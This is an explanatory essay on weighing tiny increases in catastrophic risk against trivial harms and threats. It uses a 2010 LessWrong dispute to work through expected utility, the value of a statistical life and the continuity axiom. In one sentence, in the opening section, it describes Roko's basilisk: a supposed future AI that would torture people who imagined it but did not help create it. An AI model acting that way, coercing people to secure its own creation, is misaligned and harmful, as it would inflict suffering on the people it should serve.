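# Small Increases in the Chance of Catastrophe Compared with Trivial Harms and Direct Threats

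## What is being compared, and how did the dispute begin?

Some choices are between a certain, small harm and a very unlikely, enormous one. Standard decision theory weighs the two by multiplying each harm by its probability. Few people object to that rule for everyday risks, but it is much harder to accept when the small harm is an annoyance and the enormous one is the end of humanity, and harder still when someone deliberately creates the tiny chance of disaster as a threat. Decision theorists, game theorists and moral philosophers have each worked on parts of this problem. An argument on an internet forum in December 2010 raised nearly all of these parts at once.

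The forum was LessWrong, a group blog about rationality and the dangers of advanced AI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also moderated it. On 10 December 2010 a user called waitingforgodel published a post there titled *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*. Karma is the points that LessWrong readers give and take away by voting. Seven weeks earlier, waitingforgodel had vowed that existential risk would go up by 0.0001% whenever a moderator censored a post or comment. Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky had since deleted something, and twenty minutes later, by waitingforgodel's estimate, the risk had risen by the promised amount. Every further deletion would raise it by the same amount.

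The deletions were in a thread called *Best career models for doing research?* and concerned a subject that Yudkowsky had banned in July. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes the subject as one user's argument that a powerful future AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but not helped to create it.

Waitingforgodel planned to raise the risk by sending emails, and maybe making some phone calls, to draw attention to a law that conservatives would find easy to endorse. The post never named the law, but waitingforgodel thought it would make the first superintelligent AI less likely to be "friendly", the forum's word for an AI whose goals are good for people. Each deletion would trigger one more message. The user was running an automated tool to detect deletions and planned a website that would republish the censored material as it disappeared.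 Readers voted the post down to minus 75 points.

In the comments, waitingforgodel first explained the figure of 0.0001% by saying that Yudkowsky had claimed his censorship reduced risk by about that much, and that the vow used the same number to cancel his motive for censoring. When someone asked for a citation, waitingforgodel checked saved copies of the deleted post and conceded that Yudkowsky had given no number, and that the memory was of another commenter trying to work one out. The user still maintained that Yudkowsky's remarks implied some increase in risk from the banned material.

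Most readers considered a deleted comment a nuisance, a harm so slight that people hardly count it. One of them compared the vow to threatening a kitten over the website's compliance with coding standards. But waitingforgodel thought that Yudkowsky misjudged unlikely disasters and that the vow, by correcting him, would reduce existential risk overall. So at least one party to the dispute believed there was a chance of catastrophe on both sides of the comparison. The readers' comparison of a catastrophe with a nuisance is simpler to think about.

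### Seat belts, a gun law and eight dice

In the post, waitingforgodel first asked whether a hypothetical law that fines people $100 for driving without a seat belt is blackmail, then asked the same about a $500 fine for pirating an album, a moderator who bans people for posting things he considers dangerous, and finally the vow. None of these is blackmail, waitingforgodel argued, because all are standing rules that change what people gain or lose by their behavior.

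One commenter objected that a lone individual who promised to break your kneecaps if you drove unbuckled would certainly be a blackmailer, whatever one says about governments. This is a direct threat, meaning a definite harm to a definite person unless that person complies. Another commenter, quite possibly waitingforgodel again, thought a closer analogy was a lone individual who makes gun-control legislation slightly more likely to pass every time he sees you without a seat belt, knowing that you would hate it.

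A user called Psychohistorian objected that the gun law example made a nontrivial threat look trivial. Psychohistorian wrote that slightly raising the chance of something one would merely hate is "not directly comparable", and proposed a replacement in which the man rolls eight dice each time he sees the driver unbuckled. If all eight show six, he hunts down, tortures and murders everyone the driver knows and loves.

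Eight dice all show six once in 6⁸ rolls, which is once in 1,679,616, or about 0.00006%. Psychohistorian noted that this is somewhat less likely than the vow's one in a million and that the loss is vastly smaller than extinction, so the analogy if anything understated the case. Psychohistorian also allowed that skipping a seat belt is a much lesser offence than censoring someone, which might offset this. The reply describes "the negative utility value of an FAI" as vastly worse than the gun law, but "FAI" is a slip, since it stands for friendly AI and the sense requires an unfriendly one.

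Set side by side, the threats differ in more than the size of the harm.

| Threat | How much likelier the harm becomes | The harm | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken kneecaps | Certain, if the man keeps his word | Injury to the driver | The man himself |
| Gun-law nudge | Slightly; no figure | A law the driver hates | Legislators |
| Eight dice | 1 in 1,679,616 | Torture and murder of everyone the driver loves | The man himself |
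| The 2010 vow | 1 in a million, by waitingforgodel's estimate | Existential catastrophe | An unfriendly AI, after legislators pass a law |

The gun-law version works the way the vow was supposed to, through messages that might sway other people's decisions, but it drops the stakes. The dice version keeps the odds and some of the horror, but it drops the long chain of other people in between, since the man who rolls the dice also does the killing. That was roughly waitingforgodel's complaint about it. Emailing people about a law is legal, unlike torture and murder. So neither analogy is good, and choosing between them on instinct mostly shows which feature of the vow a reader finds important.

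### Probability shift, utility and expected utility

A cyclist stops outside a shop and has to decide whether to lock the bicycle, which would certainly mean a minute of fumbling in the cold. Suppose that thieves take 3 in every 1,000 bicycles left there unlocked, and 1 in every 1,000 locked ones. The probability of theft for an unlocked bicycle is then 0.003, but leaving it unlocked raises the probability by only 0.002, from 0.001 to 0.003. This difference that the cyclist's act makes is the *probability shift*.

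*Utility* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for someone, and *disutility* is how much worse the outcome is than the status quo. Here the status quo is riding home with no theft and no fumbling with the lock. The bother of locking the bicycle is assigned a disutility of 1, and the theft a disutility of 600. The units are arbitrary, but the ratio means that this cyclist would regard a 1-in-600 chance of losing the bicycle as exactly as bad as the bother of locking it.

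The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

Leaving the bicycle unlocked has an expected utility of 0.003 × (−600) = −1.8. Locking it has an expected utility of −1 + 0.001 × (−600) = −1.6, counting the certain bother as −1 and adding the remaining risk, so locking is slightly better.

Suppose the cyclist has a cheap lock that stops only one theft in three, so that thieves still take 2 locked bicycles in 1,000. Using it comes to −1 + 0.002 × (−600) = −2.2, which is worse than the −1.8 for leaving the bicycle unlocked, so the cyclist should not use the lock. An unlocked bicycle is in as much danger as before, but locking it now shifts the probability of theft by only 0.001, and 0.001 × 600 = 0.6, which is less than the bother of using the lock. When an act changes only the probability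 of one bad outcome, its expected disutility is the probability shift times the disutility of that outcome, whatever the total probability.

The same formula applies to the vow, with a deleted comment in place of the bother and an existential catastrophe in place of the theft. But "a 0.0001% increase in existential risk" has two readings. It can mean that one chance in a million is added to the existing risk, or that the existing risk grows by a millionth of itself. If the existing risk were 10%, the second reading would give an increase of one in ten million, a tenth of the first. The post is ambiguous between the two. The commenters who did the calculation used the first reading, which is the better one to follow because it gives the change in probability directly.

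Small shifts in the chance of catastrophe also accumulate when many people cause them. One commenter told waitingforgodel that 0.0001% is a huge amount of risk, because humanity would face certain extinction if one person in six thousand did the same. The world then had about 6.8 billion people, so one in six thousand is about 1.1 million people, and 1.1 million shifts of one in a million add up to more than 100%. But no probability can exceed 100%. If the risks are independent, each can cause extinction only if the earlier ones have not, so the total is about 68%, which is short of certainty but still on the scale the commenter described.

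How strongly a threat influences its target depends on the target's own utilities. The gun-law threat works only on a driver who hates gun control, and a driver who supports it might unbuckle on purpose. In making the vow, waitingforgodel was targeting a moderator who, as the post put it, would "care primarily about one thing: reducing existential risks". The harm a threat does, however, depends on the utilities of everyone it endangers, and the vow endangers everybody.

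### Four questions in one exchange

The commenters mostly argued about several things at the same time, and a good deal of the heat came from people answering different questions.

One question is how large the expected harm is, which is the change in probability multiplied by the disutility of the outcome. Much of Psychohistorian's objection is about this question. Extinction is far worse than an unwelcome law, so swapping one for the other in an analogy makes the estimate wrong by an enormous factor. The change in probability is just as open to dispute, since nobody in the thread had measured how a few emails affect the chance of extinction.

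Multiplying assumes that both harms lie on one scale, as the bother and the theft do for the cyclist, but they may not. "Not directly comparable" could mean that no probability of extinction, however small, is worth accepting to avoid a nuisance, or that no number of nuisances ever adds up to something so terrible. It could also mean only that the gun law is an example of the wrong magnitude. Psychohistorian probably meant this milder claim, because the next step was to call one outcome "vastly worse" than the other, which is a comparison, and to look for an example closer in size. The stronger claim still matters, because if it is true, arithmetic like the cyclist's cannot settle the question.

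People who agreed on the scale and the sums could still disagree about whether creating a risk wrongs people in the way an attack does. The man with the dice has only a 1 in 1,679,616 chance of hurting anyone on each roll. Most people would say that he had done something terrible even if nobody was hurt, and the example relies on that reaction. Would they react the same way to somebody who writes to strangers about a law, when the added danger to any one person is a millionth and other people would have to act before any harm came of it? One reader accused waitingforgodel of having killed about 6,790 people on average. The user answered this sort of charge with "Actually, I just sent an email", and then complained that nobody was counting Yudkowsky in the causal chain. Both descriptions fit the same act, and an expected utility calculation can't settle which to use, because it includes only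 how likely and how bad each outcome is.

What the moderator should do depends on whether the person making the threat will carry it out, and on what other people learn from watching the target respond. Judging the vow's morality and expected harm is therefore not enough to decide. Yudkowsky could have judged the vow monstrous and the expected harm immense, yet kept deleting because giving in would invite more such vows. He could also have thought the risk negligible and given in anyway, if he cared even less about keeping a comment off the site. According to waitingforgodel, the sane response was to treat the "delete" link as if it raised existential risk by 0.0001% by itself, and to use it accordingly. By the same account, Yudkowsky held that the only correct response was to ignore the increase.

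## How does expected utility weigh a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe against a nuisance?

To multiply a harm by its probability, we need a number for how bad the harm is. That number is fairly easy to estimate for a stolen bicycle but harder for human extinction, which no one has experienced. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how to derive such numbers from a person's preferences between gambles. Their method leads almost directly to a rule for weighing a small chance of catastrophe against a nuisance that is certain to happen.

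### Measuring a harm with gambles

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. This ranking does not show whether the step from milk to coffee is bigger than the step from coffee to tea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed a test that offers the person a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass with an equal chance of containing tea or milk. If the person prefers the coffee, the step from milk to coffee is bigger.

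We can measure the coffee's utility exactly by changing the odds. Suppose the coffee is as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of tea and a 20% chance of milk. If milk has a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 100, coffee has a utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The 0 and the 100 are arbitrary, like the numbers for freezing and boiling on a thermometer, but on any scale that fits this person's choices, coffee lies four fifths of the way from milk to tea.

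The same method works for harms. Let the status quo have a utility of 0, a nuisance a disutility of h and a catastrophe a disutility of D. Then look for the probability p at which a gamble between the catastrophe and the status quo is exactly as bad as the certain nuisance:

h = p × D + (1 − p) × 0, and so D = h / p

A person who is indifferent when p is one in a billion regards the catastrophe as a billion times as bad as the nuisance.

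Hardly anyone has reliable feelings about a one-in-a-billion chance, but people can judge such a small chance by combining larger ones. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's system, a gamble whose prize is a second gamble counts as a single gamble with the two probabilities multiplied. Suppose someone finds a deleted comment exactly as bad as a 1-in-10,000 chance of a broken finger, and a broken finger exactly as bad as a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. For that person, a deleted comment must be exactly as bad as a 1-in-100-million chance of death.

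This works only if a person's preferences obey certain axioms. The person must be able to rank any two prospects, which von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted might be unrealistic, and the rankings must not be circular. Another axiom, continuity, guarantees that some break-even p exists however bad the catastrophe is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also wondered whether they had assumed what they set out to prove, since they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". A critic who objects to multiplying the utility of something like extinction by a tiny probability therefore has to reject one of the axioms, because that utility is defined as whatever number makes expected utility match the person's rankings.

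Utilities are also defined for one person at a time, and the method gives no basis for comparing them between people. Assessing a risk that falls on everybody therefore requires a common measure, such as deaths or money.

### The break-even rule

As with the cyclist's lock, only the change in probability counts, because the rest of the risk is there whichever option one takes. Suppose one can avoid a harm h that is sure to happen by raising the probability of catastrophe by p. Doing so is worse than accepting the harm whenever p times D is greater than h. The break-even value of p is h/D, the same number used earlier to measure D.

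In expected utility, a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of death is equally bad whatever the starting risk. People do not naturally judge risks this way. The study *Estimating everyday risk* notes that such an increase may seem big to someone whose risk was 1% and rather trivial to someone whose risk was 55%.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a chance of at least 17% that one of these will kill 5 billion people or more in the next hundred years. If the risk is 17%, then by the break-even rule, raising it to 17.0001% is exactly as bad as adding the same one-in-a-million chance in a world with no other risk, provided that the catastrophe itself would be as bad. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss the increase because the total risk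 is already high.

A very unlikely harm can still determine which choice is best. *A Small Chance of Disaster* (Broome, 2013) gives the example of a fire extinguisher. Your house will probably never burn down, but a fire would be so bad that even a small chance of one may outweigh the cost of the extinguisher. If an extinguisher costs $40 and would save a house worth $400,000, it is worth buying once the chance of needing it exceeds 1 in 10,000, even though the $40 will most likely be wasted.

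### The vow in deaths and dollars

One reader held 6,790 deaths against waitingforgodel. That figure is the one-in-a-million chance in the vow multiplied by the 6.79 billion people alive in 2010. Another reader supposed that it came from multiplying the population by 0.0001, but this leaves out the percent sign and would give 679,000.

An expected number of deaths is an average over possible outcomes, and here it is far from the most likely number. If waitingforgodel's estimate is right, the vow has a 999,999 in a million chance of killing nobody. The 6,790 expected deaths come entirely from the one-in-a-million chance that it kills everyone.

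*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies the same calculation to published bounds on the chance that a particle collider called RHIC would destroy the Earth. It grants that the most likely number of deaths is zero, but argues for judging the risk by expected deaths, which are the probability of catastrophe times the world's population. With 6 billion people alive, a probability of about 1.6 in 10 billion amounts to one expected death, so only a risk far below that would be negligible. One of the bounds allowed for 120 expected deaths over ten years, which the paper calls "far from adequately reassuring". The vow caused more than fifty times as many expected deaths with each deletion, by its maker's own estimate.

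For any one person the danger is small. A one-in-a-million chance of death is a *micromort*, a unit introduced by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. Shulman and Thornley cite roughly 41,000 road deaths a year in the United States, which has about 330 million people, so the average American runs a risk of one micromort on the roads every three days. Most people would not notice one more. The vow is terrible on this theory because it gives a micromort to every person alive.

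Governments put a price on risks of this size when they decide whether a guardrail or a safety rule is worth the money. They start from what people will pay for slightly safer products, or how much extra pay they demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. As *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* explains, dividing the amount people would pay by the change in their risk gives the *value of a statistical life*. If people would pay $1,420 on average to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. That is the current American figure, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated since). Despite its name, the figure describes how people trade money against small risks, such as a micromort, and doesn't put a price on a particular person.

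At $14.2 million per statistical life, a micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death) costs $14.20. Exposing 6.79 billion people to that risk would cost about $96 billion. This figure is too high for the world as a whole because it is based on what Americans pay to avoid risk, and poorer people can't pay as much. But even at a price 99% lower, the total would be almost $1 billion, compared with the nuisance of one deleted comment.

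Suppose whoever wrote the deleted comment would pay $10 to keep it up, which seems generous. If a one-in-a-million chance of everyone's death costs $96 billion, the deletion matters more than the added risk only when that risk is below about 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. One commenter thought waitingforgodel had wildly overestimated the effect of writing to people, and guessed that a few emails to a blogger would change the risk by 10⁻¹⁵ or less. At exactly 10⁻¹⁵, the expected harm would still be about $96. The vow would be no worse than a nuisance only if the emails had at most about a tenth of that effect.

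Waitingforgodel defended the vow by arguing that it reduced existential risk overall. That defence compares one change in the risk of catastrophe with another, so D cancels out and nobody needs to know how bad extinction is. The vow would be worth making if it prevented more risk than it added. But each time the moderator deleted something anyway, the vow added a one-in-a-million risk and prevented nothing. Another commenter made this point, writing that the math looked even worse now that Yudkowsky was plainly not giving in.

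### The dice and the gun law on the same scale

Suppose the driver in Psychohistorian's dice example knows and loves 150 people. The expected number of deaths per roll is 150 / 1,679,616, or about 0.00009. At $14.2 million per death, the expected loss is roughly $1,270.

The vow's 6,790 expected deaths are about 76 million times as many as the dice story's. The vow's probability is only 1.7 times that of rolling eight sixes, so nearly all the difference comes from the number of victims, which is 6.79 billion rather than 150, or 45 million times as many. Psychohistorian was right that the dice understate the case, though perhaps without realizing by how much. The dice story also includes torture, but if torture made each of those deaths a thousand times worse, the vow would still be 76,000 times as bad. For the difference between the offences to even things out, as Psychohistorian thought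 it might, censoring someone would have to be 76 million times worse than driving without a seat belt.

The gun-law example had no numbers, so suppose that a letter to a legislator raises the law's chance of passing by one in a million, the same shift as in the vow, and that the driver hates the law enough to pay $5,000 to be rid of it.

| Threat | Probability shift | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
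|---|---|---|---|
| Gun-law nudge | 1 in a million (assumed) | $5,000 to the driver (assumed) | Half a cent |
| Eight dice | 1 in 1,679,616 | 150 deaths | 0.00009 deaths, or about $1,270 |
| The 2010 vow | 1 in a million | 6.79 billion deaths | 6,790 deaths, or about $96 billion |

The assumed figures are debatable, but no plausible correction would close a gap of 19 trillion to one. A gun law would also affect many people besides the driver, some of whom would welcome it, so the nudge might do more good than harm overall. If expected utility is the right theory, the claim that the threats are "not directly comparable" is strictly false. All three are comparable in kind and differ in size, which is why one can say how badly the gun law fails as an analogy.

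### Percentage points and future people

The figure of 6,790 expected deaths assumes that the vow's 0.0001% means percentage points. If it means a relative increase instead, and Shulman and Thornley's 17% is used as a rough stand-in for existential risk, the probability rises by 0.17 in a million. That gives about 1,150 expected deaths, or $16 billion, and the dice comparison would understate the case by a factor of 13 million instead of 76 million. The conclusion here is the same on either reading.

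Whether to count future people makes a much larger difference. Someone in the 2010 thread asked why everyone was multiplying by only the world's current population, when extinction would also prevent future people from existing. The reply was that the current population gave a "very conservative lower bound", because nobody had a good way to count future people.

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of at least 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) future lives. He supposed that the Earth would otherwise stay habitable for another billion years, with at least a billion people on it at any time, each living for about a century. He considered this cautious, since people might also settle other planets. On this estimate, he claimed, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, is worth at least as much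 as 100 million human lives.

The vow raises the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, a hundred times the change Bostrom considers. On his assumptions, the expected loss is ten billion lives, more than the world's population in 2010.

Besides a long-lived planet, this conclusion assumes that a life that never begins is as great a loss as one cut short, and that humanity, if it avoids the catastrophe in question, will survive for most of the billion years. The second assumption is a strong one for anyone who thinks the risk is high today. If the chance of extinction were 17% in every century, humanity would last only about five more centuries on average, and the ten quadrillion future lives would shrink to about five billion. So although the total risk isn't part of the break-even rule, it can still affect the result through D, because a species in constant danger has a shorter expected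 future to lose.

Broome shows how much can depend on future people even when the probability is not tiny. When he wrote, more than half of the published estimates gave a chance of over 5% that doubling the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere would eventually warm it by more than 6.7°C. Warming on that scale could make the human population collapse and perhaps die out. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that this small chance of catastrophe should be the main worry about climate change. Broome replied that a 1-in-100 chance that billions of people die comes to tens of millions of expected deaths, and the World Health Organization's reports already suggested that the likely course of climate change would kill tens of millions. The deaths alone therefore do not make catastrophe the main worry, but it could still be the main worry because it would also prevent tens of trillions of people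 from ever living, on Broome's very conservative estimate.

Most of us, Broome thinks, feel that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, and it is hard to believe this and also think that extinction is appalling because of all the people who will never exist. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that if the goodness of the world is the sum of everybody's lifetime welfare, it follows naturally that early extinction would be enormously bad. This is much less clear on views on which all that matters is how things go for particular people. Some people also think the early end of humanity would be good, because of what humans do to other species.

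This disagreement matters greatly for climate policy, because the two sides of Broome's comparison are roughly equal until one counts future people. The case of a deleted comment is much easier. Even if future people are given no weight, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 6.79 billion people amounts to 6,790 expected deaths. Only someone who thinks extinction would be no great loss even to the people alive at the time could reach a different verdict.

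### A $400 billion application

Shulman and Thornley apply the same arithmetic to public spending. They list measures the United States could take against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They estimate that a decade of these measures would cost less than $400 billion and cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

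Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. An average American therefore has at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in one, and cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays all the costs at once while the benefit arrives ten years later. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year, the highest rate in official use, reduces it to $646 billion, which is still comfortably more than the cost.

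These assumptions are deliberately harsh. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a 3% discount rate and the department's central value of $11.8 million, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

On the harsh assumptions, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so they would still be worth funding if the estimate of 0.1 were a third too high. But if the true effect were 0.01 points, they would not be worth funding on either the harsh or the milder assumptions. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1 by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This judgement is reasonable, but it leaves the 0.1 as by far the least certain number in the calculation.

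The pricing of lives is better supported. A cut in risk of 0.055 percentage points over ten years is about 55 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) a year for each American. Studies of what people will pay for safety often use changes of around 100 micromorts, so the price is applied to risks of similar size to those it was estimated from.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of future generations. They argue that if governments counted it in full, even minuscule reductions in existential risk would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which voters would not accept. The case for the measures also holds without counting future generations, because about 80% of the years of American life saved would belong to people already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion.

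The same method can price a risk as small as the one in the vow. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 330 million Americans amounts to 330 expected deaths. At the current value of a statistical life, the US government could justify spending up to $4.7 billion to eliminate the risk.

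## Can an outcome be too bad to risk for any small gain?

Someone might think extinction is so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking to save a forum comment from deletion. The break-even rule can't be applied to that person's choices because they have no break-even probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom rules out this attitude, but many people want to reject the axiom as soon as they hear an example.

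### What continuity requires

Take any three outcomes, with A better than B and B better than C. Continuity requires that there be some probability p, greater than 0 and less than 1, at which B for certain is exactly as good as a gamble between the other two:

B ~ [A with probability 1 − p, C with probability p]

The symbol ~ means "is exactly as good as". If A is an ordinary day, B is the same day with a nuisance and C is a catastrophe, then p is the break-even probability h/D. Given the other axioms, any lower probability of catastrophe makes the gamble better than the nuisance. So however bad an outcome is, a small enough risk of it can be worth taking for a small gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the axiom is meant to keep a person's evaluations of gambles suitably sensitive to the probabilities.

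In the standard counterexamples, A is barely better than B, and C is dreadful. In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed a case where C is one's own death. If B is a life already going very well, it seems odd to risk death for one that goes very slightly better.

In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Larry Temkin used income instead. B is a very high income for life, A is one dollar a year more, and C is nothing. If every dollar mattered equally, $999,999 a year would be as good as $1,000,000 with a one-in-a-million risk of nothing. Most people care much more about their first dollars than their last, so they would accept only a far smaller risk. Temkin's intuition is that a well-off person should not accept any risk of nothing for the extra dollar.

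Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* extends the doubt to existential catastrophe. B is now a fantastic future for society, and A is the same future except that one person gets an extra minute of happy life. Someone who worries about extinction might refuse to accept any chance of it, however small, for that minute. Stefánsson calls this the "anti-continuity judgement", meaning that for at least some A, B and C there is no p at which the gamble is exactly as good as B.

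People may also hesitate when the gain is larger. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* gives another example, a project that would raise the world's economic output by 0.1% but add some risk of human extinction. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so one year's gain would be more than $100 billion. If the risk of death is priced as it is in the United States, and only people now alive are counted, that is roughly the cost of a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Expected utility therefore favors the project if the added risk is well below one in a million and opposes it if the risk is well above that, but many people would want to refuse in both cases.

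### Crossing the road for £5

The usual reply is that people take gambles like this all the time. Stefánsson gives the example of someone who has crossed a street, notices a £5 note on the other side, and goes back for it. They will probably end up £5 richer, but there is some chance that a car will kill them.

Suppose going back adds a 1-in-100-million chance of death, and the walker trades money against small risks at £10 million per statistical life. The expected loss is £10 million divided by 100 million, or 10 pence, so the £5 note is worth fetching. The break-even risk is £5 divided by £10 million, or 1 in 2 million. If the note had blown onto a motorway, where fetching it meant a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the expected loss would be £1,000 and the walker should leave it. A person who thought £5 was never worth any risk of death would have to leave the note in both places, however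 small the risk.

This shows that most people's behavior fits continuity where their own death is concerned. But as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) point out in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, it doesn't show that refusing such a risk is unreasonable. They reply in the same way to a textbook defence of continuity, which asks the reader to imagine a risk as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if it is reasonable to take that risk, it may also be reasonable to decline it. Stefánsson also notes that people who run back for a banknote may not be thinking about the danger at all.

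The cost of refusing grows with repetition. If the walker turns down 10,000 chances like this one over a lifetime, they lose £50,000 to avoid a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, and they value avoiding that risk at only £1,000. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this objection challenging, and reply that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing would not be. This defence is rather weak, because someone who refuses on principle will refuse every time.

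A bigger weakness of the road example is that it concerns one person's death. Someone could cross the road for £5 and still consistently believe that nobody should risk extinction for a small gain. To show that they are mistaken, one would have to argue from trade-offs they already accept to the conclusion that a small gain can justify some risk of extinction.

### A chain of small trade-offs

Temkin's argument uses a list of yearly incomes that starts above $1 million and falls one dollar at a time to zero. At each point on the list, people would presumably accept a small risk of losing a dollar for a large enough chance of gaining one. Temkin called this principle "continuity for easy cases". He argued that anyone who accepts it all the way down the list is also committed to the extreme trade-off, in which a rich person risks everything for one more dollar.

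The argument needs two more principles. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Substitution means that replacing a prize in a gamble with an equally good prize, which may itself be a gamble, does not change the gamble's value.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that Temkin's proof assumes what it is supposed to establish. Temkin gave every outcome a numerical utility and took the value of a gamble to be its expected utility. Continuity then follows without the list of incomes, because any number between two others is a weighted average of them. If A, B and C have utilities of 10, 7 and 2, a gamble with a 5/8 chance of A and a 3/8 chance of C has an expected utility of 5/8 × 10 + 3/8 × 2 = 7, the same as the utility of B.

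They replaced it with a proof that does use the list. A short version has five outcomes, running from a, which is very good, down to e, which is a disaster. Anyone who accepts the easy trade-offs agrees that there are odds at which

- b is exactly as good as a gamble between a and c;
- c is exactly as good as a gamble between b and d;
- d is exactly as good as a gamble between c and e.

Suppose that in each gamble the risk of the worse outcome is one in three. By substitution, the gamble between c and e can take the place of d in the second line. This makes c exactly as good as a gamble with a 2/3 chance of b, a 2/9 chance of c and a 1/9 chance of e. That gamble can now take the place of c in the first line, so that b is exactly as good as the following:

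a with probability 2/3, b with probability 2/9, c with probability 2/27, e with probability 1/27

At best, this gamble gives a, which is only slightly better than b. At worst, it gives e, with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3. A longer list would make the risk of disaster smaller, but no finite list can bring it to zero. A person who accepts every easy trade-off must therefore accept some risk of disaster for a small gain.

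Continuity strictly requires a gamble between a and e alone, but this gamble can also end in b or c. The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen strengthened the result in 2012 by deriving full continuity from the trade-offs between neighbors. In the example, this could work by replacing b or c, whenever the gamble ends in one of them, with the gamble that is exactly as good, and repeating this until only a or e is left. The chance of ending with e is then 1 in 15.

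### Which step should go?

Someone who still refuses to risk disaster for a small gain has to reject part of the argument. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz regard giving up transitivity as a desperate measure and look at the alternatives.

One could deny that small steps ever lead from a good outcome to a disastrous one, on the grounds that disasters are infinitely worse and finite losses cannot add up to an infinite one. But then losing some particular dollar on Temkin's list would have to be infinitely bad, even though losing the dollar before it was hardly noticeable.

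Substitution is more open to doubt, because of examples like those of the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose a cautious person finds $1,000 for certain exactly as good as a 90% chance of $3,000. Now suppose a coin has to land heads before the person can have either. The choice is then between a 50% chance of $1,000 and a 45% chance of $3,000. The person may well prefer the second, since neither option is now safe. This preference seems reasonable, but it violates Substitution.

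But the example depends on the large gap between $3,000 and nothing, whereas the gaps between neighbors on the list are small. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also have a version of the proof that avoids substitution. It applies the easy trade-offs to gambles as well as outcomes, and assumes that if c is only slightly worse than b, then anything exactly as good as c is also only slightly worse than b. So if c is exactly as good as some gamble with a small chance of disaster, that gamble is only slightly worse than b. There must then be odds at which b is exactly as good as a second gamble, which yields either a or the first gamble and so carries some chance of disaster.

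Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the easy trade-offs. Somewhere down the list, incomes go from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. A person who is sure of a satisfactory income might reasonably refuse any risk of an unsatisfactory one, even if the two are a dollar apart and the possible reward is one more dollar. Because nobody can say exactly where the border lies, the easy trade-off isn't clearly wrong at any step, so it seems right at every step. They compare this with the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, although removing nearly all the grains obviously does.

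This is hard to believe about income, because a person at the border would have to turn down an almost certain extra dollar to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a dollar. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne objected that it is irrational to care so much about which side of the border one is on when the differences are this small.

A border seems more natural for existential catastrophe. Imagine a list of disasters, each leaving one fewer survivor than the last. Somewhere on the list humanity becomes unable to recover, so a single survivor could make an enormous difference. The argument still holds, because the proof works for steps of any size, provided that each has some break-even risk. To block it, one has to say that no risk of crossing that border is worth taking for a small gain, which is the claim the argument was meant to test.

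### A threshold for catastrophe

Many decision theorists accept substitution because it follows from the *independence* axiom. Under this axiom, if two gambles have the same chance of some outcome, that outcome makes no difference to which gamble is better. Stefánsson rejects independence for other reasons, so he looks for another way to argue from the easy trade-offs to the extreme one.

His replacement is a principle about gambles between a good outcome and a bad one. If the bad outcome becomes one step worse, some reduction in its probability will exactly make up for this. Anyone who wants to maximize a continuous quantity, such as lifetime income or social welfare, will find this hard to deny, since the step can be tiny and the probability can be adjusted as finely as needed.

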